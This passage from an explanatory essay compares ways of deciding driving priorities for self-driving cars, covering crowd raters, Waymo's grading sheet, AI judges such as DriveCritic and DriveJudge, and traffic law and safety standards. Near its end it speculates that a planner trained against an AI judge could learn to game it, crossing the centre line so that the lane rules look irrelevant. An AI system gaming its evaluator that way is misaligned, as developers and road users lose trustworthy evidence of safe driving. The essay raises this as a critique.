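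Other scenes exposed faults in how the experts had written the rules. In one scene, annotators compared a video of the car changing lanes to keep well away from pedestrians on the pavement with a video of it staying in its lane, which the rulebook counted as a breach of clearance. None of the 14 annotators preferred the lane change. In another scene, 33 of 34 preferred a car that came closer to people in the road at a much lower speed over one that kept a larger gap but drove faster. The experts' clearance rule required a larger gap at higher speeds, but the increase was too small to match the annotators' judgment.

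These cases suggest a sensible division of work. Lay raters seem good at noticing that a required gap is too wide, or that a formula puts too little emphasis on speed, because they compare whole manoeuvres without having to think about the formula. But a model fitted to their answers can't be relied on to give rare but terrible outcomes the highest priority, even when the raters do.

### The 2026 retest

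Chang and colleagues reused the same judgments to test their grouped ranking of rules. With one fixed order for every scene, the ranking matched the crowd's choice 80.9% of the time. Tuning the numbers inside the rules, such as the required gaps, raised this to 81.8% on scenes not used for tuning. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share the annotators' votes and Wongpiromsarn worked on both.

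They attribute much of the remaining gap of about 20 percentage points to differences between people. The earlier study suggests that these differences explain only part of it. Roughly a quarter of the errors from the 2021 rulebook and its decision tree were on pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed. On those pairs, the rules or their order must have failed to capture something that nearly everybody could see.

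Accuracy rose further when Chang and colleagues gave each scene its own order of rule groups. They kept the safety-critical rules at the top and let the software rearrange the other four groups. Accuracy reached 85.1% when the software could swap only neighbouring groups and 86.0% when it could swap any two. They conclude that people's priorities depend on the situation.

These numbers are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it is plausible. The published procedure keeps any swap that increases agreement with the annotators' labels, and the paper describes no held-back comparisons for this test, so the orders were apparently fitted to the same scenes on which they were scored. Four groups can be arranged in 24 ways, and each scene has only 18 pairs on average, so picking the best order for each scene would raise the score somewhat even if people's priorities never changed. The whole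 gain, from 81.0% to 86.0% on the full dataset, is about 84 pairs, or less than one per scene.

One of the retuned scenes is more informative than the percentages. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The fixed order favours an evasive move, such as a lane change, because that restores the gap. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that people didn't think the car should swerve to correct a breach the pedestrians had caused. They propose that rules distinguish between danger the car creates and danger that others create.

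This would give some public support to ranking by fault, as Censi and colleagues did with collisions. But the annotators never gave their reasons. They might have thought a sudden lane change was dangerous in itself, whoever was at fault. Helou and colleagues recommended that future studies ask annotators to comment on each choice, which would help separate these explanations.

### What raters can see, and what they assume

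Videos leave out a lot of what matters in driving. Helou and colleagues note that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation, and that their videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. Some of the five annotators who seemed to prefer hitting the pedestrian may not have realised the car had hit anyone.

None of the 14 rules measured comfort or progress, and Chang and colleagues left both out of their retest because the data were too limited. The judgments therefore can't settle the puddle example, which depends on both. They are better suited to questions about gaps, lanes and giving way.

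The conditions were also narrow. The scenes took place in sunny weather on two simple maps, without bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did. Newer work doesn't always show people more. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) describes a survey of 21 people who compared simplified overhead animations of seven scenes. The researchers deliberately gave people the same picture that their ranking program used. This made the comparison fair, but neither the people nor the program could react to anything missing from the picture. The researchers don't present the participants as a representative sample.

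Even a perfect video ends, and raters have to imagine what happens next. Suppose a car crosses the line just before a blind hilltop and, by luck, nobody is coming. A rater who judges only what happens in the clip will see a quick, smooth manoeuvre, while one who judges the decision will see a reckless one. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, explain that standard methods of learning from comparisons assume people judge only what happens in the clip. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which software learns from people's judgments of its behaviour.) They propose that people also consider how capable the driver is. A fast road along a cliff edge may be the better route for an expert but a terrible one for a beginner.

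To test this, they showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the drives were legal. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, using only the answers that participants were extremely confident about.

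People who had seen the car crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that had seen no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The evidence is modest, but it fits common sense, because somebody who doubts that a car can spot oncoming traffic has a good reason to want it to stay in its lane. Researchers who ignore this will mistake the doubt for a stronger dislike of crossing the line.

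Raters' mistaken beliefs about the software they train can make it perform worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters who guided software through a small grid with dangerous squares. When the software always carried out its chosen moves, it averaged 7.9 points if the raters knew this and 3.5 if they believed that it would move at random half the time, presumably because that belief led them to steer it towards needless caution.

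The researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of the car's current driving before they judge. They also warn that a company could manipulate the answers by leaving the car's failures out of the sample. For example, a company that wanted approval for bolder driving could show raters only the car's best trips.

### Who gets to be the public

Helou and colleagues accepted only annotators who reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. They also required more than 3,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk, an approval rate of at least 97%, and a passing score on a test of easy pairs. These requirements are reasonable ways to screen out careless answers, and an experienced driver probably reads a traffic scene more accurately than someone who has never driven.

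But the requirement excludes people who don't drive, including children and many people with disabilities, who encounter cars mostly as pedestrians or passengers. The democratic argument for public raters applies most strongly to them, because they bear the risk from traffic and have never had a driver's influence over it. The requirement also excludes people who have driven only in other parts of the world, where drivers may expect smaller gaps or less strict lane keeping.

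Adding more annotators from the same pool would shrink the sampling error without fixing this. A developer could recruit pedestrians, cyclists and drivers separately and fit a w for each group. If the pedestrians' w came out at 4 and the drivers' at 2.5, a pooled sample would give a value in between, depending on how many of each had signed up.

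## Trained raters and AI judges in place of the public

Instead of recruiting the public to judge driving, a company can pay trained raters to grade it by the company's written criteria, or train an AI system to imitate such judgments. Researchers often call the results "human preference" in either case. In recent work, the humans have included Waymo's graders, five professional annotators in a study from the Chinese car maker Li Auto, and a single researcher. The criteria matter at least as much as the people, because a rater who follows a grading sheet applies the priorities of whoever wrote it.

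### Waymo's grading sheet

In 2025 Waymo published 4,021 recorded driving segments that show rare events, such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and flooded streets. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) puts such events at less than 0.03% of daily driving. Researchers can see the raters' grades for 479 segments, but Waymo hides the grades for another 1,505 and uses them to test other people's software.

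A rater first watches the segment and marks the moment when the car has to make a decision. One of Waymo's models has proposed up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds, and software has cut these to about a dozen varied ones. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be good driving, and grades each from 0 to 10. Every trajectory starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault:

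| Criterion | Typical fault | Base deduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Braking needlessly or too cautiously | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, or changing lanes for no reason | 1 |

Under the base deductions, one safety fault counts as much as two efficiency faults. A trajectory that hits somebody but is otherwise faultless would get 8, and so would one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. Waymo treats 6 as the lowest grade for safe and feasible driving. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults, and a car that hits somebody has often reacted late as well, so the grades for crashes are presumably much lower in practice. But the deduction for the worst faults is then left to the raters' discretion, which is the part of the sheet that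 outsiders can't check.

At the puddle, a car that crosses the centre line commits a legal fault and scores 8. If it crawls through the water in its lane, it scores 9 for one efficiency fault, or 8 if the rater also thinks it braked too much. Staying in lane therefore scores at least as high as crossing. The deduction for crossing is the same whether the car spends one second or three on the wrong side, whereas the penalty w applied to every second.

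Raters can also see what happened next, because their software shows how each trajectory would have fitted around the recorded movements of other road users. This makes near misses much easier to judge than in a short video, but it may also lead raters to excuse a risky move that happened to end safely, such as pulling out just before a blind hilltop.

### From three grades to a score

Driving software can produce any trajectory, but the raters have graded only three per scene. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score therefore measures how close the software's trajectory is to each of the three after three seconds and after five. At 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the allowed distance from a graded trajectory after five seconds is 1.8 m sideways and 7.2 m lengthwise. The limits are tighter after three seconds and at lower speeds.

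A trajectory within the limits earns the full grade of the one it matches. Outside them, its score falls quickly:

score = grade × 0.1^(e − 1)

The term e is the error divided by the allowed distance, taken in whichever direction is worse. Suppose the raters gave a trajectory 10, and the software's trajectory is 2.7 m to one side of it after five seconds. The allowed distance is 1.8 m, so e is 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.16. The benchmark takes the best result from the three graded trajectories, averages the two time points, and raises anything below 4 to 4. If e is also 1.5 at three seconds and the other two trajectories are no closer, the software gets 4.

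The floor is reasonable for a trajectory far from all three, since it may be perfectly good driving that nobody graded. But a trajectory that exactly matches one the raters graded 0 also gets 4. As a result, a planner that earns 10 in two thirds of the scenes and the floor in the rest averages 8, the same as a planner that loses two points in every scene. One disaster in a hundred otherwise perfect scenes lowers the average by only 0.06. (Strictly, the benchmark averages over 11 categories of scene, so this varies a little with their size.)

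An older way to evaluate such software is to measure how far its path is, on average, from the one the car took. Across 19 entries to the benchmark, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relation between this distance and the raters' score. WayNet stayed unusually close to the recorded path but scored below most other entries, while HMVLM strayed further than many and scored near the top. The researchers conclude that distance alone isn't enough. That seems right, because a scene often has several good responses, but the mismatch doesn't establish that the raters' score is the better measure. To check the score itself, they improved a baseline model with rare-event training, more cameras and several attempts per scene, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. The rise is what one would hope for, but any sensible measure should pass such a test.

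### Training on the grades

Developers soon used the score for training too. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that takes in images and text and trained it to predict trajectories, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events. They then used reinforcement learning on the 479 public sets of grades, with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. The model came first on the hidden test in Waymo's 2025 challenge.

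| System | Reinforcement learning | Hidden-test score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | Rewarded for staying close to the recorded path | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | None | 7.736 |
| Poutine, before the last stage | None | 7.91 |
| Poutine | Rewarded by the raters' score | 7.986 |

Xu and colleagues argue that Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA did because Poutine's reward matched the test. But the systems also learned from different recordings, and Poutine would have led this table without any grades. The grades added only about 0.08 points, though this took fewer than 500 graded scenes. In a separate run, Rowe and colleagues kept 63 of those scenes out of training, and the score improved on them as well, so the model hadn't just memorized the answers.

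The best published result of 2026 is only slightly higher. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, report 8.135 on the hidden test, against 8.079 for the previous best. They used an existing model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses a trajectory. They left the model unchanged and trained a small controller to set how strongly the reasoning influences the trajectory. A planner would lose slightly more than their 0.056-point lead if its score dropped from 10 to the floor in one scene out of a hundred. Two systems from November scored lower, with *SWIFT* (2026) reporting 8.005 and *NativeDrive* (2026) reporting 7.86. The *NativeDrive* score is the highest among the methods its paper lists that don't use reinforcement learning.

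Rowe and colleagues report that the path the car actually took scores 8.13 on the public scenes. It falls short of 10 because the raters sometimes preferred another response, and perhaps also because none of the three graded trajectories was near it. Seo and Joa's software scored 8.30 on 358 of those scenes, which they had kept out of training. The software may be choosing better responses than the person or system that was driving, or it may have become good at landing close to the kind of trajectories Waymo's raters like. Either would raise the score, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

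A test in which the software drives would help show whether a higher rater score makes a car safer. Seo and Joa ran such a test in a simulator, where their controller completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the unmodified model. But they had trained that controller to stay close to recorded drives, not to raise rater scores, so their test doesn't answer the question.

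### DriveCritic and its one judge

An AI judge that agrees with human raters can grade far more driving than they can. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, built one at the chip maker NVIDIA because they thought the second NAVSIM score penalized sensible driving. That score checks whether the car stays near the middle of its lane, so a human driver who moves over for a few seconds to leave room beside an obstacle fails. They collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories, each with a recorded human drive and an alternative. In some pairs, one trajectory keeps its lane better while the other makes more progress. In the rest, the two differ only in progress.

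The paper's main author alone judged the 1,166 test pairs, using a guideline the author wrote and refined along the way, and left out pairs that were too close to call. No human judged the 4,564 training pairs. For pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, the researchers assumed that the recorded drive was better. For the others, the language model GPT-5 chose, following instructions based on the author's guideline. GPT-5 agreed with the author about 82% of the time.

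The trained judge, which uses camera images and a map of the scene, picked the author's choice in 76.0% of the test pairs. The NAVSIM score matched the author's choice in 41.4%, which is worse than guessing, but the researchers had deliberately looked for scenes that the score was likely to get wrong. GPT-5 without the special instructions matched it in 55.2%.

The author preferred the recorded drive in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing the recorded drive would have been right 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the AI judge. The judge can't use that rule because it isn't told which trajectory is the recorded one. Still, the labels mostly favor what the human driver did, and a developer could get much of the same information from demonstrations. The judge also changed its answer in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories. Song and colleagues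 acknowledge that they relied on one annotator and never measured whether a second would agree.

### DriveJudge and the rules that don't apply

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), also at NVIDIA, asked a broader group of annotators a simpler, yes-or-no question. The annotators watched recorded human driving that had scored badly on NAVSIM's rules and judged whether it followed "reasonable driving practices" in that scene. They judged 10,732 segments, which the researchers cut into 33,577 two-second clips, about 15% of which counted as failures. The annotators accepted a car that crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, but not one that stayed in the opposite lane too long.

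In DriveJudge, an AI model looks at the scene and decides which of seven rules should count. The rules include lane keeping, driving direction, progress and collisions. Ordinary code then calculates the score from the chosen rules alone. At the puddle, the model would in effect decide whether to apply w or set it to zero. Unlike with DriveCritic, a developer who disagrees with a score can see which rule the model dropped.

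The researchers used the annotators' answers to teach DriveJudge when to drop a rule. If annotators called a drive reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, the researchers labelled that rule irrelevant to the scene. Given one reasonable clip and one unreasonable clip, the largest version of DriveJudge scores the reasonable one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the NAVSIM score. The researchers instruct the model to treat the collision rule as critical whenever other road users are visible, although the formula itself would allow the model to switch that rule off too.

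On DriveCritic's test pairs, DriveJudge agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time and DriveCritic 76.3%. Sun and colleagues had first removed 304 of the 1,166 pairs as ambiguous, such as a choice between creeping forward and standing still. A measure of distance from the recorded drive, which always picks that drive, matched the labels in 608 (70.5%) of the remaining 862 pairs. Before the removal it would have matched them in 912 pairs, 304 more, so the recorded drive appears to have been labeled the better choice in every removed pair.

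It is also the number of progress-only pairs in which the author had chosen the recorded drive, which was always the slower one in those pairs. If these are the same pairs, the cleaned test contains no progress-only case in which the slower trajectory wins, and a judge that always favoured speed would get every progress-only case right. Many of the removed pairs may have been close calls, but somebody at a company decided that they were, and that decision seems to have removed the progress-only examples that favoured caution.

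### Style and safety as separate questions

Other researchers use human judgments to adjust a trained planner, a method called preference fine-tuning. The planner first learns from a large amount of ordinary driving, then from a small amount of data about what people prefer. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used their system, TrajHF, to make a planner at Li Auto more aggressive.

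Most of the "human feedback" in TrajHF's training came from drivers' actions. The researchers looked for moments when a driver had taken over from the software, sorted them into classes such as "too conservative", and used them to find scenes where driving style matters. Software labelled most of the clips and people checked a sample. Training rewarded paths close to the one an aggressive human driver had taken.

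Five professional annotators compared the results on 199 clips. They judged which trajectory better matched the required style, so in effect they assessed aggressiveness rather than driving quality. They rated the fine-tuned planner as at least equal to the original in 75.2% of comparisons, against 65.3% for a version that only imitated the aggressive drivers. Ties count as successes, so a planner identical to the original would have scored 100%. The annotators thought the original was more aggressive than the fine-tuned planner in about a quarter of comparisons.

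In one published example, the original planner stays behind vulnerable road users, while the fine-tuned one enters the oncoming lane to pass them. The annotators could confirm that this was more aggressive. A developer who read only that the planner was "aligned with human preference" might not realise that nobody asked the people being passed.

A general preference can also hide a rater's judgment about safety. A rater who prefers a quick trip to a slow one may have overlooked a near miss, or may have noticed it and decided that the time saved was worth the risk. For a method called PreSa, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore asked people to compare pairs of simulated drives on how well the car completed its task, and separately to label each drive safe or unsafe. For comparison, people also gave general preferences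 that covered both.

PreSa learns from the task preferences while requiring the planner to respect the safety labels to a set degree. During training, software raises the weight on safety when the planner falls short of that degree and lowers it when the planner exceeds it. Developers therefore don't have to choose the weight, but they still choose the required degree. In a test with a simulated drone, raising the required degree from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where 1 is the limit, and lowered the task reward from 0.60 to 0.54.

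In two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn, human evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for a planner trained on general preferences. PreSa also did slightly better at the tasks. The percentages fit 30 drives per task, which would make the difference about five drives out of 60. PreSa was also trained on more data, since each pair came with two safety labels as well as a preference. The result is promising, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from asking two questions and how much from having more answers.

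A separate safety label could still help with a problem from the Reasonable Crowd study, where models fitted to public votes ranked hitting a pedestrian as preferable to hitting a car. The label keeps a rare collision from being outweighed by thousands of votes about lane position. But a yes-or-no label doesn't show how severe a collision is, so someone would still have to add a measure of severity.

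### Consistent answers to a company's question

Trained raters have advantages over lay raters. Waymo's raters can replay a scene with its camera images and a map instead of judging a short simulated video. They can also learn the law on emergency vehicles, which many drivers only partly remember. A written grading sheet also gives outsiders criteria to dispute. Song and colleagues complained that Waymo's score had no public rubric, so nobody could tell what separated a 7 from an 8. Xu and colleagues published the deductions, which answers most of that complaint, but it still applies to the discretionary deductions.

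Agreement among trained raters is weak evidence that they are right. If they all use a sheet that makes one safety fault equal to two efficiency faults, they will agree on grades that most of the public might reject. Hiring more raters would only reproduce the same ratio more precisely. Waymo's sheet also has no separate line for comfort, for a driver stuck behind the car, or for a cyclist who feels crowded. A rater can count a close pass as a safety fault, but the cyclist has no say in what distance counts as too close.

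Companies could keep the trained raters and restore some public input by asking lay raters to help set the deductions on the scoring sheet instead of rating the scenes. For example, they could show people one trajectory with a near miss and another with three efficiency faults. If most people preferred the second, a near miss should lose more than the 3 points deducted for the efficiency faults. Trained raters could then apply the new deduction consistently.

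That would not stop developers from optimizing for the grader. Once software has trained on a score, a higher score is no longer independent evidence of better driving. The obvious check is to have new raters judge what the trained software does, instead of measuring its distance from trajectories graded earlier. Li and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both had people do this, which makes their small studies more convincing in this respect than the much larger Waymo benchmark.

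AI judges make the problem harder, because a planner can be trained against them millions of times. Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a training reward in future. Its AI model decides which rules are relevant from a view of the scene with the planned trajectory drawn on it, so a planner trained against it might learn to cross the centre line in whatever way makes the lane rules look irrelevant, even when there is no puddle to avoid.

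## The case for law and safety standards deciding

Elected legislatures write traffic law and courts interpret it, so a company can't change it at will the way it can change its own grading criteria. Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, thinks this law already settles most of the questions that developers have been asking drivers and raters.

### Driving as a social contract

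Gerdes developed the argument with collaborators at Ford. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview with Gerdes, traces the project to Ford's policy of always following the law. The group wanted to know whether the policy applied to automated driving, and when, if ever, a car could ethically break a traffic rule.

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the duty of care, each driver's legal obligation to act with reasonable care towards other road users, who owe the same in return. The traffic code spells out much of this duty, and courts fill in the rest. The researchers regard the result as a social contract that reflects how society wants to balance safety and mobility. On this view, a developer whose cars keep to the contract has met the ethical as well as the legal obligations of driving.

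Obeying the traffic code can sometimes get somebody killed, but D'Amato and colleagues argue that the code is only one part of the law. In 1987, for example, a California judge wrote in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), Texas's highest criminal court held that leaving a lane is no offence if it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

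The general version of this is the necessity defence, in which a driver admits breaking a rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Under Florida's jury instructions, the driver must have reasonably believed there was an emergency and must not have caused it intentionally. The threatened harm must have been significant and imminent, with no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the rule, and it must outweigh the harm the driver caused. A driver who broke a rule to avoid hitting a scooter rider who had fallen into the road would probably meet these conditions, but one who did so to avoid a jolt from a puddle would not, since discomfort is hardly a significant harm.

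### From legal duties to a planner

D'Amato and colleagues turn the argument into four principles for driving software:

- The car keeps a strict duty of care to each road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or reduce an imminent collision, if there is no lawful way to avoid it, following the rule would do more harm, and the manoeuvre doesn't breach the duty to anybody else.
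- It otherwise obeys every explicit rule, such as a speed limit.
- Where a rule calls for judgment, with words such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so", it chooses manoeuvres that keep traffic moving, provided they carry no unreasonable risk.

To apply these principles, the planner keeps three margins around the car. Anything outside the widest margin leaves enough room for a comfortable response. The middle margin is the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks a collision. What the car may give up depends on which margin somebody is about to enter:

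| What the planner predicts | What it tries first | What it may give up if that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No breach of the duty-of-care margin | Comfort, everyone's margin and the traffic code | Comfort |
| Somebody too close, but no collision | Everyone's margin and the traffic code | The margin to that person, for a reasonable time |
| A collision | Avoiding it with everyone's margin and the code intact | The margin to that person, then the traffic code |

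The car always keeps the safety margin it owes to anyone else. If it can't avoid a collision while keeping that margin, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact. Engineers could write this ranking as a rulebook, but its order comes from legislation and court decisions. That is close to what Censi and colleagues wanted when they wrote that engineers shouldn't choose the main priorities.

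In the paper's main example, a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line to avoid the pedestrian, then returns. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian.

In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerdes defends this outcome by arguing that people who follow the rules should be able to travel safely, so it would be wrong to swerve into a driver who had nothing to do with the emergency. Gerdes also doubts that software could work out which crash would do less harm, because too much depends on how people react and on the details of the impact. That doubt may weaken as prediction improves. Even now, a pedestrian is usually far more vulnerable than someone wearing a seat belt, and most annotators in the Reasonable Crowd study preferred hitting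 the vehicle. The argument about people who follow the rules doesn't depend on prediction, so a defender of the rule could accept that it sometimes leads to the worse crash.

The rule forbids the car from bringing an uninvolved person inside the duty-of-care margin, even if doing so wouldn't cause a second crash or hurt anyone. Suppose the car and a vehicle in the next lane are both travelling at 20 m/s when the pedestrian steps out. The car can't stop in time, but it could change lanes and end up 30 m ahead of the other vehicle. With the earlier numbers, Mobileye's safe-gap formula gives a minimum gap of 40.4 m if the developers assume that the driver behind will brake at 4 m/s², so the car must stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. If they assume 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 22 m, so the car changes lanes and nobody is hurt.

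D'Amato and colleagues recognise this danger and warn that too large a margin can rule out evasive moves. They consider Mobileye's distance considerably longer than the law requires, but they don't give a formula for the legal distance. The abstract of Gerdes's talk *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* describes a simple model that translates reasonableness into engineering terms and leaves "some freedom for variation across developers". In the lane-change example, whether the pedestrian is hit could depend on how a developer uses that freedom.

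Whether the Tesla may cross the line to avoid the puddle depends on the wording of the local code. If the code forbids crossing in all cases, the car has to stay in its lane. If it lets drivers cross to avoid a hazard or obstruction, the developers have to decide whether a large puddle counts as one, much as they would with a rulebook. D'Amato and colleagues would allow a car to cross the line to get around a double-parked vehicle, as long as crossing is reasonably safe.

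### The objection to "naturalistic driving"

Gerdes's position conflicts most directly with having cars learn from ordinary drivers. Some people in the industry favour what Gerdes calls "naturalistic driving", in which a car speeds if the drivers around it are speeding. Gerdes replies that there is no legal basis for this, especially for a company that claims to follow the law.

Another argument for letting the law decide is democratic control. When a city lowers a speed limit, human drivers may ignore the change, but a fleet that follows the traffic code will slow down as soon as its maps or sensors register the new limit. D'Amato and colleagues therefore think strict compliance gives lawmakers a more effective tool than they have ever had with human drivers. A company that copies human driving instead would let existing driving habits override later changes in the law.

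The researchers admit that strict compliance may make the cars slower or less useful. They want developers who think a rule obstructs traffic without improving safety to raise it with regulators, because that is more transparent than letting each company choose which laws to follow. This is a good answer for an outdated rule, but it is less convincing for a rule that lawmakers wrote expecting people to bend it, because the society that accepted the rule may never have wanted perfect obedience.

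Gerdes had considered that problem in an earlier chapter with Sarah Thornton, *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, which includes a section on whether software should treat traffic laws as constraints or as costs. They note that drivers often expect one another to bend the rules, for example by exceeding the limit in the left-hand lane of a highway, but call the thought of programming a robot to do so "somewhat unsettling". Contrary to Gerdes's later work, *Ethics of automated vehicles* argues that current traffic rules don't suit automated cars, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples, and proposes "ethical goal functions" to guide the cars instead. Somebody would still have to write those functions, and lawmakers would have less control over the result.

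### What the safety standards require

Engineering standards could supply the precision that traffic law lacks. But Abouelazm and colleagues found no definition of safety that fits a reward function, and the two main international standards on vehicle safety, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, do not provide one and were not meant to.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that fails. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could keep control. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, with stricter design and testing at each step. At level D, the standard suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. This target applies to the electronics, so planners with a w of 1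 and a w of 5 could run on the same computer and meet it equally well.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as when fog hides a pedestrian from a working camera. The Waymo that detected flood water and drove into it anyway is a plausible example. Developers look for conditions that could cause such hazards, set a criterion for how much risk may remain, and collect evidence that the car meets it. A badly chosen weight could count as a flaw in the specification if it led to a hazard. The standard comes much closer to governing the planner's priorities than ISO 26262 does, but it leaves the developer to choose and justify the criterion.

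UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers safety evidence for the whole vehicle. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the puddle, the claim might be that the car crosses the centre line only when the risk of a head-on crash is acceptably low. The argument might be that it crosses only when it can see far enough ahead, and the evidence might come from simulations and recorded drives. An independent assessor could ask whether the sensors see that far in heavy rain, when large puddles appear. The company still has to define "acceptably low", because UL 4600 sets no threshold for acceptable risk.

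European law uses the same division between faults and other hazards, and adds a benchmark. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is more concrete than an appeal to reasonableness, but the word "overall" could allow lower risk for one group to offset higher risk for another. Suppose human-driven taxis injure 6 passengers and 4 pedestrians over some distance, while a driverless fleet would injure 2 passengers and 5 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 10 to 7, so on a natural reading the fleet passes, although it injures more pedestrians.

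### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has gone further than most countries in writing a legal test of how a vehicle drives. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary decides whether it passes, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the government to write those principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall.

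The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles, which include obeying traffic laws and the Highway Code, responding to hazards proactively, behaving predictably, and interacting safely with all road users. Another principle is to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which would at least call the invented taxi fleet into question, since it injures 25% more pedestrians. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", rank the principles, or explain what should happen if two of them conflict. The department left passenger wellbeing to other parts of the regulatory system.

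Another principle is relevant to how developers learn from recordings. If a company uses data from human drivers to show that its car is safe, those drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the traffic rules. A public authority, rather than the company, therefore partly decides whose driving counts.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early British deployments to be too small to give statistically significant results, and crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. Police data are also unreliable in some areas. The department instead chose to describe careful and competent driving through behaviours that examiners can test.

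This again relies on trained raters, now working for the state. The British agency that runs driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. In its work on automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A state examiner has no commercial interest in the result, but faces the same difficulty as the company's graders in turning a general idea of good driving into marks.

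CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments on the draft. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had never listed a vehicle as automated under an earlier 2018 law, so British courts and regulators have had little practice with rules for automated vehicles.

### The UN regulation and American law

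Representatives of national governments approved global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 at a United Nations forum on vehicle standards. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show that it follows traffic rules and poses no unreasonable risk.

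The rules exist in two forms because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, governments have six months to object to it, and it will fail if more than a fifth of the member countries do. It therefore can't enter into force before late January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month. Global Technical Regulation 26 covers countries including the United States, each of which decides how much of it to put into national law.

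*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the draft. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their cars after sale. The draft states its requirements for driving in words. For example, the car must not cause a collision and must aim to reduce the severity of a crash it can't avoid. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements.

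In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that must by law be specific and objective, and a test based on a competent driver would fit awkwardly among them. In March 2026 Sidley reported that there was no federal regulation for automated driving systems and thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would expand the authority of the regulator, NHTSA, and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists safety cases and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions among the guidance's possible chapters, with public comments open until 31 July 2027.

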